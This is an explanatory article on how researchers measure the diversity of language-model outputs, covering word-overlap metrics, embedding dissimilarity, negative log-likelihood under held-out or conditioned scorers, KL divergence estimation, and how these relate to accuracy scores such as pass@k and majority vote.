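# Measuring how varied a language model's answers are: held-out likelihood, embedding dissimilarity and their relation to accuracy

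## What varies between answers, and the quantities used to measure it

A language model writes an answer by randomly drawing one piece of text at a time according to probabilities it computes, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. Output diversity is the extent to which such answers differ. Diversity is necessary when a writer wants ten story ideas, or when a system samples many solutions to a problem and keeps one. Researchers have no standard way to measure it. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 188 papers that tried to do so and found more than 100 names for the measures, with some measures having several names and some names covering several measures. Two quite different measures in current use are negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the answers are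 under another model, and embedding dissimilarity, which measures how far apart the answers are after an encoder model has turned each one into a list of numbers.

Take the question "What is 15 × 12?" and suppose that a model returns four solutions:

- Solution A: 15 × 10 = 150 and 15 × 2 = 30, so the answer is 180.
- Solution B: Ten fifteens make 150, two more fifteens make 30, and together they come to 180.
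- Solution C: Doubling 15 and halving 12 leaves the product unchanged, and 30 × 6 = 180.
- Solution D: 15 × 10 = 150 and 15 × 2 = 20, so the answer is 170.

B rewords A. C reaches 180 by another method. D repeats A almost word for word but contains a mistake that changes both what the text states and the answer it reaches.

| Pair | Wording | Meaning | Method | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
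| A and B | different | same | same | same |
| A and C | different | different | different | same |
| A and D | nearly the same | different | same | different |

No single number can capture the differences in all four columns. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* counts the different final answers in a sample, which gives two here because A, B and C share one. A measure based on shared words would instead place A close to D and far from B. The better measure depends on the use. A tutor looking for several ways to explain multiplication wants C and has little use for B, whereas a system that takes a vote over final answers gains nothing from the difference between A and C.

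### Within one model, between agents, across prompts

The four solutions form a response set, meaning several answers to one prompt. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) defines a diversity measure as a function that takes one response set and returns one score. Averaging these scores over many prompts gives a score for the model.

The order of those two steps matters. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and scored them in two ways. With D for any diversity measure and N for the number of prompts:

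per-input diversity = (1/N) × Σ D(response set for prompt i)

cross-input diversity = D(the first answer to each of the N prompts, pooled)

A model that always gives the same answer to a given question would score zero on per-input diversity, but it could still score high on cross-input diversity because the questions differ. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) computes every diversity statistic within a fixed question so that differences between problem statements are not counted as differences between responses.

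Answers can also vary between agents, which are copies of a model that answer the same question, possibly after separate training. If one of three agents always writes solution A, another always C and the third always D, their pooled answers look varied although no agent varies its own answer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two forests that contain the same 50 species. Every plot in one forest holds all 50, while each plot in the other holds a single species that changes from plot to plot. A species count over the whole forest is the same for both, so ecologists separate diversity within plots (alpha), diversity between plots (beta) and diversity of the pooled whole (gamma).

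For one family of measures the three fit together exactly. If every model contributes the same number of answers, and the measure is the average cosine dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, each answer's pairing with itself included, then

pooled diversity = average diversity within models + diversity between the models' average answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. The average spread within a model was 0.144 and the spread of the pooled answers was 0.301, which leaves 0.157 for differences between models. Sampling a single model would therefore miss slightly more than half of the pooled spread. Their study re-examines *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which reported that single models repeat themselves and that different models converge on similar ideas. The strength of that evidence is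 in dispute, but the two claims are separate and need separate measurements.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Even for a single response set, "diverse" can mean several things. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that uses of the word in fields from ecology to energy policy involve the same three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Increasing any one of these increases diversity if the other two stay fixed. Stirling holds that all three are necessary for diversity and that none is sufficient alone.

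His examples show how measuring only one property goes wrong. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but most people would call the mixed group more diverse because of its greater disparity. An electricity system may draw on three very different sources but get 90% of its power from one of them. That system has high disparity but poor balance, and might reasonably count as less diverse than an even mix of three more similar sources.

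Entropy is the usual way to combine variety and balance in one number. If category i holds a share pᵢ of the items, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is zero when everything falls in one category and log n when n categories have equal shares. The effective number of categories, exp(H), is easier to interpret. Among the four solutions, the answer 180 has a share of three quarters and 170 has a share of one quarter. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.56 and the effective number of final answers is about 1.75, compared with 2 for an even split.

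The metaphors about time show how much variety and balance can differ. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. Of these, 617 offered exactly one comparison. Those 617 contained 11 different comparisons, including a pickpocket, a weaver and a sculptor, but 85.1% of them compared time to a river, so the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. Disparity also affects this count, because merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would lower it and splitting "river" into finer kinds would raise it. Stirling makes the general point that counting categories, or judging the balance between them, requires first deciding which differences are large enough to make a category.

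Language research measures these three properties unevenly. Estève and colleagues found 78 papers that simply count categories, 52 that measure disparity by averaging the distances between pairs, and only three that measure balance by itself. Entropy and related measures appeared in 21 papers. No measure in the survey combined disparity with either of the other two properties.

### Right answers, and the steps of training

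Diversity does not measure correctness, so studies of reasoning report it beside one or more accuracy scores. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use three. Accuracy@1 is the share of questions a model gets right with a single answer, which they generate by always taking the most probable next piece of text. Majority vote takes the most frequent final answer in a response set as the system's answer. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

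The four solutions pass on both of the last two scores, since 180 wins the vote and appears at least once. The two scores can differ on harder questions. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about 81% for 16 attempts. But the vote will usually fail if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, even if the system cannot tell which one. The score is therefore well suited to tasks where a program can check each attempt, but generous on other tasks.

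Diversity and accuracy both change as a model trains. A training round is one cycle in which a model generates answers, a filter of some kind selects among them, and further training (fine-tuning) on the selected answers adjusts the model. Developers may repeat the cycle several times. Post-training is the longer process that turns a pretrained or base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. It commonly has three stages:

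- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce demonstrations of good answers, written by people or by other models.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Some methods raise the probability of the better answer directly, while others first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own answers and makes high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

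Diversity often falls over the course of this process, though the stage at which it falls differs between models.

### From shared words to shared meaning

The earlier practice was to count words. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were trying to cure chatbots of replying "I don't know" to almost everything, and needed a number that would show improvement. They counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

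distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of words generated

On Twitter conversations their best method raised distinct-1, the version for single words, from 0.023 to 0.051.

Self-BLEU works by comparison instead. BLEU is a score from machine translation for how many n-grams a sentence shares with reference sentences. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, took each generated sentence in turn, used all the other generated sentences as its references, and averaged the results:

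self-BLEU = (1/K) × Σ BLEU(sentence i, the other K − 1 sentences)

The scale runs against intuition, since a higher self-BLEU means less diversity.

Both measures are easy to compute and need no judgement about meaning, but ignoring meaning can make them misleading. Counting numbers and symbols as words, solutions A and B contain 31 words, of which 22 are different, giving a distinct-1 of 0.71. A and D contain 32 words, of which only 15 are different, giving 0.47. Distinct-1 therefore rates A and B, which use identical reasoning, as much more diverse than A and D, which reach different answers. The ratio also favours short answers, because longer texts reuse common words. Kirk and colleagues used a version of distinct-n that corrects for this.

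Li and colleagues had already reported, in a footnote, that adding an established technique for varied output increased lexical diversity without increasing semantic diversity, as when a model produces "I haven't a clue" as well as "I don't know". Tevet and Berant illustrate the difference with two groups of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Both groups vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. The first includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the second includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and other replies with a similar meaning.

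Word-based and embedding-based measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an openly released family of models, from its base version to a finished reasoning model. On story-writing prompts, the length-corrected word measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding dissimilarity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who saw only the word measure would have concluded that post-training had made the stories far more varied.

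Tevet and Berant describe a general way past wording: take any score for the similarity of two sentences, average it over all pairs in the response set, and reverse the sign. Everything then depends on the similarity score. The common choice today starts from an embedding, the list of numbers that an encoder model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content lie close together. As a formula it is just e = f(text), with e a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such vectors a and b:

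cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To calculate the cosine similarity of two vectors, we multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths, which removes the effect of length. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Embedding dissimilarity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the response set.

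### Probability and surprise

Negative log-likelihood avoids comparing answers with one another and starts from the probabilities in a model. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z) / Σ exp(z′), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

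The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Sampling temperature, written τ, controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. It divides every score z before the scores are converted to probabilities, so exp(z) becomes exp(z/τ). If a model at a temperature of 1 follows "15 × 2 =" with "30" with probability 0.9 and "20" with probability 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "30" to about 0.99. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.75, so solution D's error appears in about one draw in four. Diversity figures measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

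The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer y to a prompt x is

NLL(y) = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(each token)

A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to an answer's negative log-likelihood (NLL), and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. People call this quantity surprise because less likely tokens add more. Perplexity puts NLL on a per-token scale and equals exp(NLL / T) for an answer of T tokens. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

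Entropy, which measured balance between categories above, applies equally to a model's own distribution p over answers. There it is the average surprise of the model at its own samples, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y). For the choice between "30" and "20" it is 0.33. Cross-entropy brings in a second model, q. The samples still come from p, but q supplies the probabilities:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

If q gives "30" and "20" equal chances, the cross-entropy is 0.69.

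A likelihood score depends on which text is scored and which model scores it. The toolkit from Zhu and colleagues scores generated text under a fixed reference model and real text under the generator. Perplexity in language research usually means the second score, and Tevet and Berant point out that it tracks diversity poorly. A chatbot that can only produce "I don't know" has infinite perplexity if the real text contains any other reply. A model that picks every token with equal probability also has an extremely high perplexity, although its output is about as varied as possible.

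KL divergence is the extra surprise that comes from scoring p's samples with q in place of p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Kirk and colleagues used it as a penalty in reinforcement learning, subtracting 0.05 times the divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its supervised version. Rearranging the formula gives H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q). The average NLL of one model's answers under another can therefore rise because the answers have become more varied, or because they have moved away from those to which the scoring model assigns high probability.

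## Negative log-likelihood under a held-out model

A researcher can measure how surprising a model's answers are without access to that model's own probabilities, by using a second model to assign a probability to the text. The model that wrote the answers is called the sampler, and the second model, which only scores them, is called the held-out scorer.

### Computing the score

For one prompt, the procedure is:

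1. Draw several responses from the sampler, keeping the temperature and the maximum length the same throughout.
2. Join the prompt and one response into a single text and run the scorer over it. The scorer writes nothing. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. Take the probability of the token that does come next in the response, and convert it to minus its logarithm. Ignore the tokens of the prompt.
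4. Add up these values to get the total NLL of the response. Dividing by its length gives a rate.
5. Do the same for the other responses and average the results.

Averaging again over many prompts gives a score for the sampler. The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and dividing nats by ln 2 converts them to bits. Suppose the scorer gives the four tokens of a response probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1 and 1/8. Their negative log-likelihoods are 1, 2, 0 and 3 bits, for a total of 6 bits.

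Step 2 needs the prompt because it makes some answers predictable. For example, "180" is an unlikely way to begin a text but a likely reply to "What is 15 × 12?" The same set of responses can also score differently under a stronger or weaker scoring model, so Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, treat diversity as a property of the responses, the prompt and the scoring model together.

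### Totals, rates and length

An answer's total negative log-likelihood grows with its length. If every token has a negative log-likelihood of 1 bit, a 10-token answer totals 10 bits and a 100-token answer totals 100. A model that learns to write out more of its working will therefore tend to get a higher total, even if it writes the same working every time.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes this growth but makes the result depend on the scorer's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. For the same total surprise, a tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens gives a higher score per token. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the usual remedy of dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter, a digit or a space takes one byte, and letters from other alphabets take two or more. A text has the same number of bytes whichever scorer is used.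 If the 6-bit response above occupies 12 bytes, it scores 1.5 bits per token and 0.5 bits per byte.

Khoriaty and colleagues normalise by bytes partly to keep the rate independent of the scorer's tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it does not become independent. The per-byte rate is a product of two quantities that both involve the tokenizer:

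bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

They tested this with untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each token takes log₂ V bits. A larger vocabulary raises the bits per token but reduces the number of tokens needed to cover the text, and the two effects do not cancel. The total number of bits was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, both with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, had scores 0.88 bits per byte apart on the same English text.

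That gap is large by ordinary standards. When Khoriaty and colleagues scored 48,705 responses by crowd workers with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the middle 90% fell between 0.65 and 2.20 bits per byte. Trained scorers may differ by less than untrained ones, but comparing bits per byte across scorers is still unsafe. Using a single fixed scorer mostly removes the problem, though the per-token and per-byte rates can still diverge if the sampler moves from prose to equations, because symbols usually take more tokens per byte.

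Neither rate removes the influence of length completely. The opening tokens of a text often have a higher negative log-likelihood than later ones, since the scorer has little context for them. For this reason, *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares perplexities from several models to detect false statements, excludes up to five opening tokens of each question from its normalisation. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a similar pattern in models' own probabilities, where the effective number of choices at each token usually falls as the answer goes on. A model that starts to write longer answers can therefore get a lower rate even if its choices at each position are as open as before.

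The method of averaging matters too. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and totals 30 bits, while another has 90 tokens and totals 90 bits. Their rates are 3 and 1 bits per token, which average to 2. Dividing the combined 120 bits by the combined 100 tokens gives 1.2, because the longer response then has more weight.

A simpler mistake is to divide by the full length of a response when it was too long for the scorer and only its beginning was scored. If the first 500 bytes of a 1,000-byte response have a negative log-likelihood of 400 bits, the rate is 0.8 bits per byte, but dividing by all 1,000 bytes would give 0.4. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, describes this error for truncated documents.

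Researchers have not settled on one of the three forms. Khoriaty and colleagues used bits per byte because it worked better than totals in their experiments, and they say they did not investigate why. The total has the advantage of splitting exactly into a part due to variety and a part due to the scorer.

### Entropy plus divergence

Let p be the sampler's distribution over complete answers and q the scorer's. The expected total NLL is then the cross-entropy H(p, q), so it splits into entropy and divergence as before:

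expected NLL = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Only H(p) measures variety. The divergence can be large even for a sampler that never varies its answer.

If a question has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and the scorer assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their NLLs are 0.51, 2.32 and 3.32 bits. The table shows the expected score for four samplers.

| Sampler | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected NLL (bits) |
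|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Same probabilities as the scorer | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |
| X, Y and Z equally often | 1.58 | 0.47 | 2.05 |
| Always Z | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

The sampler that always answers Z has no variety, yet it scores well above the one that spreads its answers evenly. Expected NLL is the average of the three answers' fixed NLLs, weighted by the sampler's probabilities, so it is highest when the sampler always gives the answer with the highest NLL, which here is Z. Training a model to maximise NLL under a fixed scorer would therefore push it towards a single answer, the one to which the scorer assigns the lowest probability.

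A milder version of this can happen in ordinary training. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write every solution in an unusual notation, its answers may become more alike while their NLL under an outside model rises. Conversely, a model that switches from always answering Z to choosing evenly among all three answers becomes more varied, but its score falls from 3.32 to 2.05.

Dividing the expected total surprise by the expected length gives (H + KL) / average length, so H and KL remain separate terms. Averaging the individual rates gives no such simple decomposition when responses differ in length, because each response's surprise is divided by its own length.

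### A fixed model, another agent or a copy

When the scorer is a fixed outside model, q stays the same across training rounds, so a change in the score is the change in the sampler's entropy, H(p), plus the change in its divergence from q. Separating the two requires access to the sampler's probabilities. The sampler's average negative log-likelihood on its own answers estimates H(p), and subtracting that estimate from the score leaves the divergence.

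The level of the score still depends on which outside model the researcher chose. *Ask a Local* says that perplexities from different models are not generally comparable because the models differ in tokenization, architecture and training data. It therefore rescales each model's values so that the tokens of the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A study of diversity can avoid this problem by using one scorer throughout, and repeating the analysis with a second scorer would show whether the trend depends on the choice of scorer.

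Another agent can also act as the scorer. If that agent is also trained in every round, q changes along with p, and the score can move even if the sampler stays the same. Suppose the sampler continues to choose evenly among X, Y and Z while training shifts the scoring agent's probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The sampler's score rises from 2.05 to 2.93 bits only because the scoring agent has narrowed its own range of answers. Scores from different rounds are therefore not measured on the same scale.

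If the held-out model is identical to the sampler, the divergence is zero and the expected NLL equals the sampler's entropy. Two theoretical results support using NLL to estimate entropy. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) proves, for a class that includes the usual kind of language model, that the average NLL of many sampled texts approaches the entropy, and that the probability of an error above any given size shrinks exponentially with the number of texts. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that, with high probability, the NLL per token of a single long text is close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions as it generated that text.

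Yang and colleagues used the second kind of result in measuring a model's branching factor, the effective number of choices at each token, which is the exponential of the entropy per token. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy at every step from all the candidate tokens. For long outputs, where this takes too much computation, they used the NLL of the sampled text, which needs only the probabilities of the tokens that appeared. With 50 samples per prompt from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, they found that post-training usually reduced the branching factor to between a fifth and a half of the base model's.

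This works only if the copy's probabilities match those used to sample the text. Developers often sample with a cut-off that discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a model gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the cut-off discards Z, the model draws X and Y with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, and its entropy is 0.76 bits. Scoring those samples with the original probabilities gives 0.92 bits, because 0.1 of the probability is still assigned to Z, which can no longer appear. Yang and colleagues sampled with such a cut-off, so they used the rescaled probabilities in their calculation. Sampling and scoring at different temperatures causes the same kind of mismatch.

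This affects any graph that compares agents scored by one another with a single model scored by its own copy. If agent 1 gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and agent 2 gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, each agent has an entropy of 1.16 bits. Their answers average 2.84 bits when scored by each other, while those of a single model with the same entropy average 1.16 bits when scored by its copy. The gap of 1.68 bits is entirely KL divergence, which is zero when a model is scored by its copy.

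The two agents together offer more variety than either alone, but far less than the gap suggests. Pooling equal numbers of their answers gives X, Y and Z shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, with an entropy of 1.52 bits, which is 0.37 bits more than the single model. Pooling two agents adds at most 1 bit to their average entropy, because 1 bit is enough to identify which of them wrote an answer, whereas the KL divergence between them has no upper limit. This matters for multiagent fine-tuning, which trains copies of a model on different answers so that they specialise. Specialisation directly raises the divergence between agents, whether or not each agent's own answers become more varied. A fair comparison would score both systems with the same fixed model, or compare the entropies of their pooled answers.

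### Measuring divergence between agents directly

If the aim is to know how far apart two agents are, KL divergence is a more direct measure than NLL because it leaves out each agent's own entropy. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, start from the standard method. Draw M answers from agent p, find the probability of each answer under both agents, and calculate

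estimated KL(p ‖ q) = (1/M) × Σ log [p(y) / q(y)]

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. For agents 1 and 2 above, the log ratio is 2.81 bits for X, 0 for Y and −2.81 for Z. The true divergence is 1.68 bits, but a single draw of Z from agent 1 would give an estimate of −2.81, even though divergence is never negative. With M samples, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/M.

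Amini and colleagues reduce the variance by using more of the probabilities that the models already compute. At each position in a sampled answer, their method replaces the log ratio for the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two agents' next-token distributions. They prove that the estimate is still correct on average and that its variance is never higher than the standard method's. In tests on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of the methods compared. A popular alternative that is never negative sometimes had unbounded variance.

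KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, so computing a single figure for a group of agents requires a rule for combining pairs. A natural rule is to average over all ordered pairs.

Researchers working on multiagent fine-tuning have estimated pairwise KL divergence between agents with likelihoods from Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Those likelihoods can't give the KL divergence, which depends on each answer's probability under the two agents. Gemma assigns an answer the same probability regardless of which agent wrote it. Suppose one agent always gives solution A to the multiplication problem and another always gives solution C. Their KL divergence is infinite because each gives zero probability to the other's answer, but Gemma's likelihoods for the two agents will be identical if it assigns A and C the same probability. Conversely, two identical agents can appear to differ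 if a small sample from one happens to contain answers that are less likely under Gemma.

Likelihoods from Gemma have the advantage of a fixed scale, because Gemma does not change between rounds. They measure how differently a third model scores the agents' answers. This difference may rise and fall with the divergence between the agents, but it is not an estimate of that divergence as the formula defines it.

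### The same number as a fluency score

Researchers in text generation have long used the same quantity to measure fluency, treating low perplexity under a large language model as a sign that generated text is fluent. A rise in NLL after training could therefore be interpreted as greater diversity in one paper and worse writing in another. The known faults of the fluency score also apply to the diversity score.

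*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that editors had selected for quality. Under GPT-2 large, the passages' perplexities had a mean of 412 and a standard deviation of 3,546. Many passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages generally had lower ones. For example, two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately, but 60.6 when joined together. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers shorter, their NLL per token may therefore rise even if the answers are no more varied.

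Repetition, by contrast, lowers NLL. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of every passage twelve times, the text got worse, but mean perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84. This also makes NLL unreliable as a measure of diversity, because repetition within an answer has no bearing on whether the answers differ from one another. Five responses that each repeat a different phrase are a varied set, but each would have a low NLL.

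Removing only the final punctuation mark raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280 in a version of the data without the filter on very short passages. A full stop is usually easy to predict, so it lowers the average. A length limit that cuts off responses could raise the score for the same reason.

The problem persists with scorers newer than GPT-2. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, studied ways of making models write about a chosen subject, such as carrots. They measured perplexity with an outside model, OLMo2-13B, because they did not know how each method would alter the sampler's own probabilities. A larger model rated fluency from 0 to 2, and its ratings matched those of human raters exactly in 1,004 of 1,188 cases. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0.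 The share of distinct words in each text, a far simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

Examples from Macocco and colleagues show how a correlation of zero can arise. A text that only repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, or about 2.1 bits per token. Two plain sentences about the nutritional value of carrots scored 5.15. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" is grammatical but scored 50.31, or about 5.7 bits per token, because it is short and puts a familiar word in an odd place. They also found that fine-tuned models often scored high because their style was more complex and original. One wrote of "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Macocco and colleagues still think perplexity may be suitable for comparing models, but consider it less reliable for judging individual texts.

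Unusual wording raises the score because NLL depends on the probability of every token in a response. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the NLL of the correct answer into three parts: the negative log-probability of replying with one of the listed options at all, that of choosing the correct option, and that of using the exact words that express it. Accuracy depends only on the choice of option. When they compared 49 trained models with different tokenizers, most of the difference in bits per byte came from the first part. In open-ended answers, form can account for even more of the NLL. Solutions A and B to the multiplication problem use the same method and reach the same result, but a scorer could easily give them very different NLLs.

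A high score also doesn't reliably indicate that people will find a text surprising. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by five recent language models, on eleven qualities including surprise, originality and creativity. It used perplexity under the base version of Llama-3-8B as an automatic measure of surprise. The correlations between perplexity and the ratings were weak and nearly all negative, the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. Readers rated the stories one at a time, so the study does not test whether NLL tracks differences within a response set, but it is evidence against treating a high value as a sign of fresh ideas.

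In the extreme case of noise, a sampler that draws tokens at random produces text with a very high NLL. The score is partly right, because the sampler's entropy is also high. But a sampler that returns the same string of gibberish every time can score just as high with zero entropy. Scoring each response separately cannot distinguish the two samplers. That requires comparing responses, which a scorer can do if it processes them in sequence, with the earlier ones in context.

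## Likelihood of each answer given the earlier ones

Khoriaty and colleagues measure diversity by scoring how likely each response is given the earlier ones. Their measure relies on in-context learning, in which a model's predictions adapt to patterns in the text it is processing, with no change to its weights. For example, after one or two copies of a gibberish string, the model assigns the next copy a probability close to 1.

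### The curve of conditional surprise

Their method joins the prompt p and n responses into one text, with the labels "Response A:", "Response B:" and so on, and runs the scorer over the whole. For the k-th response it computes

aₖ = −log₂ q(rₖ | p, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / (number of bytes in rₖ)

where q is the scorer's probability. The first value, a₁, is the ordinary NLL per byte, since only the prompt comes before the first response. If the responses resemble one another, the later values fall. If they have nothing in common, the curve stays flat. A single pass gives all n values for one ordering, because the scorer predicts each token from everything before it.

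The scorer is a base model. Post-training would have shifted its probabilities towards an assistant's style, and the score would then partly measure how closely the responses match that style.

The values depend on which response comes last, so Khoriaty and colleagues shuffle the responses and average the curve over many orderings, usually 50 or 100. With only three orderings, two of their five test sets changed rank. They also divide bits by bytes before averaging. An earlier version of their code averaged the two separately, and correcting this changed the main results by up to 17%.

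The last point of the curve, aₙ, is the number they use. It splits into two parts:

aₙ = surprise of a response on its own − what the other responses reveal about it

In one test with Qwen2.5-3B as the scorer, ten paraphrases of the same content averaged 0.80 bits per byte when each was scored on its own and 0.16 when each was scored given the other nine, a reduction of 0.64. Ten responses in several formats, such as a recipe, a poem and a piece of code, averaged 0.78 on their own and 0.31 given the others. Ordinary NLL, which scores each response on its own, is therefore nearly the same for the two sets, while the last point of the curve, which scores a response given the other nine, is about twice as high for the varied set.

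Conditioning on the earlier answers also partly solves the problem a fixed scorer has with unusual samplers. The expected surprise in total bits is still entropy plus divergence, but the divergence is now from the scorer's updated predictions. For the sampler that always answers Z, a few Zs in the context make another Z likely, so the surprise falls from 3.32 bits towards the true entropy of zero.

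How far the curve falls depends on n. Khoriaty and colleagues treat n as a setting of the measurement and hold it fixed in any comparison. They expect the curve to keep falling towards zero for any sampler with a limited number of modes (distinct kinds of response). That cannot be right in general for independent draws, because earlier responses do not determine which response the sampler will draw next, and the average surprise cannot go below the sampler's entropy. But nobody knows how close a curve is to that limit after five or ten responses, so n should still be held fixed in comparisons.

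When n is fixed, the final surprise rises with the number of modes. In one experiment, sets of 20 responses to "Write a short piece about rain" used between one and ten formats, including haiku and legal disclaimers. The final surprise rose each time the number of formats increased, from 9.3 bits per response with one format to 77.8 with ten.

The amount that other responses "reveal" is only the scorer's estimate of mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. True mutual information is never negative and is the same in both directions, but the estimate can be negative and can change when the texts are swapped. Khoriaty and colleagues measured how much seeing a text in one of 15 formats reduced the bits needed to encode another text. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average reduction was 60.5 bits when the two texts had the same format and 1.9 bits when they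 had different formats. With GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, a text in a different format made the next one 3.7 bits more surprising. A scientific fact in the context, for example, can make a haiku harder to predict, because scientific prose almost never breaks a line after three words. Swapping the two texts in a pair changed Qwen's estimate by 5.6 bits on average, about three times the average reduction of 1.9 bits between different formats.

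Across four Llama models used as scorers, the average effect of a different format improved with model size, from a loss of 4.9 bits at 1 billion parameters to a saving of 2.1 bits at 70 billion. The differences between the two directions did not shrink correspondingly.

### Noise and the coherence factor

Random characters still fool aₙ. Under Qwen2.5-3B, noise averaged 7.18 bits per byte on its own and 6.68 after nine other samples of noise, far above any real text. Nobody wants a measure of creative variety to put noise first, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply by a coherence factor:

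C = 2^(−h), where h is the average bits per byte of the responses, each scored on its own

C is the reciprocal of per-byte perplexity. It is 0.5 for responses that average 1 bit per byte and about 0.008 for responses that average 7. The final score is C × aₙ, in bits per byte.

The score was tested on five kinds of artificial response set, with ten responses per set, five prompts for each kind and 100 orderings. According to the description of the experiment, the sets with several modes drew on five formats, but a caption in the same paper gives three.

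| Response set | Predicted score | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-3B | aₙ (Qwen) | C (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | low | 0.04 | 0.05 | 6.68 | 0.007 |
| Several modes, words scrambled | low | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| Several modes, coherent | high | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| One mode, paraphrased | low | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Coherent and incoherent mixed | middle | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

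The factor suppresses pure noise, and both scorers put several coherent modes above one. Two other predictions failed.

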